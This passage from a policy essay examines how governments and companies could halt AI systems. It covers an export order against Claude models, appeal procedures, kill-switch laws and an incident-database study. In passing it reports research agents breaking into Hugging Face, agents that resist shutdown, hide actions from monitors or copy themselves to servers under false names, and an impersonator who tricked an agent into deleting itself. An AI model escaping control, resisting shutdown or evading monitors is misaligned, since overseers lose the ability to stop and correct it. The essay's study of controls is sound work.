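The drilling moratorium had published reasons too, but they were poor. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers, the Interior Department suspended drilling in water deeper than 500 feet for six months, which halted work on 33 wells. Companies that served the rigs sued, and on 22 June, less than four weeks after the order, Judge Martin Feldman blocked it. He found that the department had not explained why a failure on one rig made all the others an immediate danger. Its report had also wrongly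 implied that outside engineers endorsed the moratorium.

The department issued a new suspension on 12 July that was based on equipment type instead of water depth and had more evidence behind it. It covered much the same rigs, so the court's ruling did more to improve the government's reasons than to help the companies. The department lifted the suspension on 12 October, after writing new safety rules.

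| | Claude models | Boeing 737 MAX | Deepwater drilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | No | Yes | Yes, but partly misleading |
| Condition for restarting | Private agreement | Published list of corrections | New safety rules |
| Court review | Customer dropped its suit | Available, but Boeing supported the grounding | Judge blocked the first order |
| Length | 18 days | 20 months | About four and a half months, with a gap |

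### Precaution or punishment

Many people suspected that the June order was retaliation. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. The Cato Institute argued that if such limits were lawful and necessary, they should apply to those models too.

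Two courts have since reached opposite results on the Pentagon's labels, though neither case was about the June order. In August a federal judge in California found that one label was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a similar label under another law. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority saw the label as a response to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not as punishment for speech. Anthropic had challenged that ruling by mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

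There is also evidence against the suspicion. The warning came from Amazon, which had billions of dollars invested in Anthropic, and the government lifted the controls within three weeks. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so Anthropic did not remain the only target. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank that strongly opposes the administration, concedes that another government might have acted similarly.

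I don't think the public evidence shows the order was retaliation, but even an honest official would have trouble proving it wasn't, because the letter gave no reasons anyone could check. The same secrecy would hide favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines a government that gives one political party early access to a new model before an election and refuses it to the other.

### Appealing after the halt

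A right of appeal need not delay an emergency stop. If an appeal automatically suspended the order, a company could keep a dangerous model running just by filing one. The order should take effect first and stay in force during a quick, independent review. When the danger is slower, such as a model that gives poor medical advice, the government can usually hold the hearing before it orders a stop.

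American aviation law already has a procedure of this kind for pilots and airlines. When the FAA revokes a certificate with immediate effect, the holder has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether there is an emergency. The board must answer within five days and decide the whole appeal within 60. Under those deadlines, Anthropic could have had an answer on the emergency by 19 June, 11 days before the controls ended. A ruling on the whole case might not have come until August, after the models were back. The early deadline matters most because a short stop can otherwise end before anyone has reviewed it, as happened in Legion's case.

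An order halting an AI model should state the suspected danger, the evidence and what would end the halt. If some evidence must stay secret, a judge and a technical expert with security clearance could examine it and test the disputed technique on other models. The reviewer should be able to narrow the order or cancel it, for example by restoring everything except hacking tasks. Customers also need a way to take part in the review, since a company that depends on the government's goodwill may prefer not to sue.

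The order should also expire after perhaps 14 days unless the government renews it with stronger evidence. In the earlier example, a 5% chance of danger justifies a stop, but if a week of testing lowers the estimate to 1%, the stop should end.

The appeals court's September ruling offers a rough test of fairness. The court rejected Anthropic's due process claim because the Pentagon had promptly told the company that it was excluded and why, and had let it contest the decision. Lutnick's letter gave prompt notice but hardly any reasons. It is uncertain whether a court would require as much for an emergency export order.

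### What the federal framework leaves open

Ten days before the withdrawal order, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release, and stated that nothing in the section on the framework authorised mandatory licensing. Perez notes that the executive order does not specify who may halt a model already in use.

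The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but kept it secret. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found in October that outsiders still did not know which models it covered. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Public information therefore does not establish what evidence would justify another order like Lutnick's, or how a company could appeal. Bills in Congress would create explicit stop powers.

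The government has good reason to keep some of the tests secret, since publishing them could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass, but it can still publish the rules. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export controls have long used published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the methods of assessment stayed classified. For AI, the government could likewise publish the hacking abilities that trigger a review and the deadline for a decision, without revealing the test questions.

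## Kill-switch laws and the record of AI incidents

Lutnick's June order relied on an export rule because no American AI law lets officials halt a system that is already running. Few other countries have such a law either. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something. None of the seven specifies the sequence for shutting a system down, who may restart it, or what evidence a restart requires.

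### What existing laws allow

The table shows the three laws that reach a system while it is running, and the best-known American proposal.

| Measure | Who may stop what | On what evidence | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | The person overseeing a high-risk system may halt it | Not specified | Law, but postponed to December 2027 for many uses |
| South Korea's informatization act, Article 60 | The head of any central government agency may tell a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown | Imminent harm to life or body | In force |
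| Vietnam's AI law, Article 12 | Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system, and state agencies may require it | A serious incident | In force since March |
| AI Kill Switch Act (United States) | The Secretary of Homeland Security may order a company to restrict or shut down a leading model | A listed incident that has already happened | Bill in a House committee |

The European provision is a design rule that requires providers to build high-risk systems so that an overseer can interrupt them with a "stop" button or something similar and halt them in a safe state. The Act does not define a safe state or explain when the overseer should press the button. Under another postponed article, a company using the system must suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk. Regulators can take a system off the market, and the Commission can make a provider withdraw a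 general-purpose model, but no public authority may press the button itself.

South Korea's law requires a company to obey an emergency shutdown request unless it has good cause to refuse, but the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function. A company that never built one could presumably cite the lack of one as good cause.

The closest thing to a shutdown requirement in American AI law is a California provenance rule, which cuts off one customer but leaves the system running for everyone else. Since August, it has required AI providers to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer mark its output.

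*AI Kill Switches*, a CSET explainer (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), lists further bills in Congress and an executive order that California's governor issued on 18 September to advance the creation of a kill switch. Britain had no binding AI statute as of July.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off one account or every user, and shut the system down.

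The Secretary could order any of these steps, in proportion to the danger, after a "covered incident". Such incidents include a system sabotaging a shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal nobody intended, as well as unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn its users and confirm that it had complied, which the department would have to check.

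The bill's appeal procedure resembles the one for American pilots and airlines. A company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration while the order stays in force, and the Secretary has five days to answer. But a pilot's appeal goes to a separate agency, while under the bill the official who gave the order also reconsiders it. If the Secretary doesn't answer in time, the request counts as refused. Independent review begins only when the company goes to a federal appeals court. The order has no expiry date, and the bill sets no conditions for restarting.

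The bill might not cover the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a covered incident must happen outside structured testing, while the July attack began in OpenAI's internal test of an unreleased model. The bill's definition of red-teaming requires the test to be "controlled", so a lawyer could argue that this one stopped qualifying when the agents reached the internet. Even then, the bill might still not apply, because OpenAI did not offer the research model to anyone. Congress could fix this by covering models that companies use internally.

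Timing is another weakness of the bill, which gives a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI linked the July attack to its own agents on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 4 August, long after Hugging Face had cut the agents off. The Secretary could act sooner on other information, but the bill does not ensure that anyone provides it. California's law on frontier models requires developers to disclose an incident to an authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but it does not give the authority power to stop the model.

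DW objects that the Kill Switch Act would still depend on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. The bill provides for inspections and for fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an order. A company that takes in more than $7.3 billion a year from a model takes in more than $20 million a day, so the fine alone might not be enough to make it comply. The Attorney General could also seek a court order, which probably would be enough.

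Lieu wants the bill passed before this Congress ends on 3 January. If it fails, he will be better placed to try again, because he is joining the leadership of the new Democratic House majority. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists mandatory kill switches among ideas with bipartisan support. But President Trump could veto a bill, and the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that he has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry.

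### Four questions about any stop

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) warns that it is still dangerously unclear who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Perez similarly asks, about every kind of machine, what people can stop, who may order a stop, what evidence is enough and whose knowledge counts.

Even a simple stop button can go unused when someone is in danger. In February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, although one button stops the whole machine, anyone may press it, and the danger is visible to people without training. McCluskey died ten days later.

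A chemical plant is harder to stop because cutting the power mid-reaction can cause an explosion or a toxic leak. Trained operators shut it down in a fixed sequence, and instruments show them when a reading has crossed a preset limit. This process relies more on expert knowledge, so it can exclude the worker who notices the danger first. After a refinery fire in Richmond in 2012, California authorized every refinery employee to recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge to order one.

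On a railway, stopping one train puts it in the path of the next. In 1898 the rules of London's Metropolitan Railway required the guard of a stalled train to go back at least three quarters of a mile along the track and lay small explosive charges. The next driver had to stop when one went off, and to treat the absence of any further signal as a sign of danger. Today a passenger who pulls the alarm between stations alerts the driver, who can continue to the next platform, where it is easier to get out. This works only if passengers know that someone has heard them. At Holland Park in London in 2013, about thirteen people climbed out of a smoky train onto the track because they saw little or no response to the alarm.

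An AI agent combines these difficulties and can also resist being stopped. One company may run the model, another the agent's software and a third the email service it uses. Each can halt only its own part of the system, and no single body has authority over all three. Much of the evidence comes from the developer, which loses money if the system stops. A hospital that notices a fault must tell the provider but has no say over whether the same system keeps running elsewhere.

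### A stopped train that was not safe

On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. He set too few hand brakes to hold the train on their own. The air brakes helped hold it, but they needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. Later that night the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters cut its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, following the railway's instructions.

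This put out the fire but also cut off the air supply to the brakes. The pressure leaked away, and shortly before 1 am the train began to roll. It derailed in the centre of the town, where fire and explosions killed 47 people. The Canadian government responded with new rules for securing stopped trains, including a ban on leaving a locomotive attached to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods unattended on a main track.

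The firefighters stopped the right machine for the fire they could see, without knowing what else depended on it. Halting an AI agent could cause the same problem. Suppose an agent turns off a pump's pressure alarm for a two-minute test, and an operator halts it after one minute. The halt stops the agent but leaves the pump without an alarm. A safe halt would have to switch the alarm back on, or at least give the operator a list of everything the agent had left unfinished. That list should come from a record the agent cannot alter.

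### What stopped harmful AI systems

Perez also studied how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, using the AI Incident Database, a non-profit's public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. The October 2026 version of his study starts from 1,480 incidents. He used 80 to develop his method, then had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently classify the other 1,400 from a summary and up to eight reports on each. The models first filtered out incidents in which AI was not central to the harm, leaving 1,213. For each of these, they recorded what, if anything, stopped the system and whether it could have been stopped.

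Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the incidents, or 80%. In most of the other 241, an institution stopped it. Companies withdrew systems in 76 cases, agencies stopped 58, courts 41, and platforms or cloud providers 34. A technical cut-off inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch, stopped only 32.

The models classified none of the 972 cases as impossible to stop, even in principle. In 340 cases, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but a legal or technical element was missing. Perez classed the missing element as legal when the means existed but nobody had clear authority to use them or require their use, and as technical when someone would first have had to build the means.

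| | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Non-agentic systems | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems assisting a person's decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The last three rows sort the same 632 cases by how independently the system acts. The missing element was legal in 80% of them, but the split matters more than the total because the cases need different remedies. A new legal power to stop a system would not have helped much with self-driving cars that could not detect the danger. In the case of a biased risk score, no official had the authority to suspend it, and a better off switch would not have provided that authority.

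These figures need some caution because the two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of incidents and on whether a stop was possible in only 60%. Chance could explain much of the agreement on the first question, since two coders who each answered "no stop" at random four times out of five would agree on that answer 64% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. Perez resolved the disagreements using rules fixed in advance and his own judgement. He also checked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

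The legal share depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez told the models to treat deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as a legal gap, because the main thing missing was a duty to remove it. But he also accepts that nobody can reliably screen out such content beforehand, which is a technical gap. Both models cited the rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. Counting those 249 as technical would lower the legal share from 80% to 41%.

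The result for agentic systems rests on few cases, and most of them are very different from the July agents. Of the 30 with a technical gap, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots and six were software agents. Agentic systems were stopped in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for non-agentic ones. One possible reason is that regulators can already suspend self-driving cars' permits. Resistance to a stop appeared in only two of the 1,213 incidents.

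The 80% figure describes the incidents in the database, not AI in general. The database depends on public reports, mostly about things that went wrong, so it rarely includes stops that quietly prevented harm. It is also hard to say what counts as a stop. The study counts Uber's suspension of self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, but not a shopping centre's withdrawal of its security robots within days of one hitting a child. It treats Robodebt as stopped by a court, although the government had already stopped raising debts by income averaging. Still, the overall pattern is fairly robust. Nothing stopped the system in 83% of the 677 incidents that the two models classified identically.

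### From one account to a data centre

Feldgoise and colleagues explain that an AI system can be interrupted at many levels, each with an owner who controls the switch. Each owner can act narrowly or broadly, for example by blocking one network address or thousands. The table combines their examples with a similar list from Perez.

| Where somebody intervenes | What stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
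| One account or network address | One customer's use | The same person under another account |
| The agent's tools, such as email | That kind of action | The agent, through another channel |
| The server running the agent's software | The agent program | A copy started elsewhere |
| The model | Everyone's use of it | Instructions already sent |
| One chip or a whole data centre | Everything running on it | Copies in other data centres |

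If an online shop's agent starts emailing customers' card numbers to a stranger, suspending the shop's account with the model provider is probably enough to stop it, and the provider's other customers would notice nothing. If the agent has copied itself to rented servers under false names, nobody may know which account to suspend and several companies might have to act together, and in either case the emails already sent can't be retrieved.

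Feldgoise and colleagues want whoever orders a stop to establish the source of the incident, the least disruptive measure that would end it, who controls that measure, and how to check that it worked. An agency would need much of this information before an emergency, along with phone numbers for cloud companies, because it would be too late to start gathering these details while agents are copying data.

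In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI stated in November that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. If 700 agents each acted once every five seconds, they would take 4,900 more actions in that time, and the output they had already produced might still take effect. But 35 seconds is short compared with the 13 hours the July agents needed to gain administrator-level access at Hugging Face. Deciding to halt is likely to take much longer than the halt itself. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had found the agents' message board and let the run continue.

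### Copies nobody can switch off

A developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, even if ordered to. The Kill Switch Act would also not cover many developers who give their weights away, because it applies only to companies that earn at least $500 million from a system they host or otherwise provide access to.

Ordering everyone to delete their copies would be hard to enforce. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-app company, delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. The commission had to rely on the company's sworn statement that it had deleted them, because outsiders cannot readily confirm that no copy remains.

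Perez would instead give governments emergency power over the companies that host models, rent out computing power or carry agents' requests to their tools. No law he examined covers this infrastructure. The power would reach the largest models, which need a data centre, but not a small model running on a laptop.

### The harm a stop can do

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* raises the concern that shutting down a model could disrupt businesses that depend on it. The damage from a halt can also continue after it ends. After the 2010 moratorium on deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, rigs left the region, drilling permits fell by about 71%, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, though the oil spill itself must have contributed.

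Perez gives a more dangerous example: an agent managing a country's electricity takes power from the desalination plants that supply most of the country's drinking water. Halting the agent would not restart the plants, which could take days to recover. He would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an interruption, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or keep water flowing. The Kill Switch Act only asks the Secretary to consider requiring companies to have a way to move users to a backup system or an earlier version.

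Such fallbacks also make it easier to act early. In the earlier example, stopping a model was worthwhile if the chance of danger exceeded 2%. If hospital staff can do 80% of the system's work with paper forms and telephones, they lose only a fifth as much when it stops, so stopping it is worthwhile if the chance exceeds 0.4%. The hospital has to practise this, because staff who have never used the paper forms will not manage 80% on the first day.

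### Stolen keys, false alarms and unpressed buttons

Attackers may want to control a kill switch or disable it. In 2017, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant, built to reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. An attacker may also simply ask an AI system to shut down. In a documented case that Perez cites, an agent deleted its files and shut itself down at the request of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

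Giving more people the power to stop a system speeds up the response but also gives thieves more credentials to steal. If 50 people each have an independent 1% chance a year of having their credentials stolen, there is a 39% chance that at least one of them will. If a halt requires two people's approval, the chance that a thief gets enough credentials falls to 9%, but halting takes longer. A company could let any one of the 50 pause a single agent and require a second approval only to shut down a model for everyone.

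The same staged approach helps with false alarms. In 2018 passengers on Greater Anglia, a British train operator, maliciously used the emergency alarm 219 times, causing more than 4,100 minutes of delay, an average of about 19 minutes each time. A railway can tolerate these delays, partly because an alarm between stations does not stop the train automatically. For an AI system, the first response to a doubtful alarm could be to slow the agent or remove its access to payments while somebody investigates. The Kill Switch Act lists measures of this kind, from slowing a model to shutting it down.

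Some harm happens too quickly for any of these stages to stop it. Perez wants the law to require a delay before certain actions become irreversible, for example by holding a large bank transfer or keeping deleted files recoverable. Because delays have drawbacks, he would limit them to actions whose potential harm justifies them.

The opposite problem is that people often fail to stop things when they should. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but according to a study Perez cites, they do so only about 3% of the time. Practice and reminders may help. After McCluskey's death, Boston's transit authority ran a campaign telling riders to use the emergency buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. One case doesn't prove the campaign worked, but drills for AI operators would be cheap to try.

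Equipment that an agent controls should also have a switch that works without the agent. If an agent lets an oven overheat while a child is home alone, a stop command in an app won't help if the child has no account. Perez would require a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use without a password or technical knowledge.

Another way to deal with reluctance to shut down an AI system is to make stopping the default, as the railway did when it told drivers to treat silence as danger. Researchers have proposed AI chips that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renews their permission. Nobody would then have to order a shutdown, but a missed renewal could disable a hospital's software when nothing was wrong, and anyone who could block renewals could shut down the chips.
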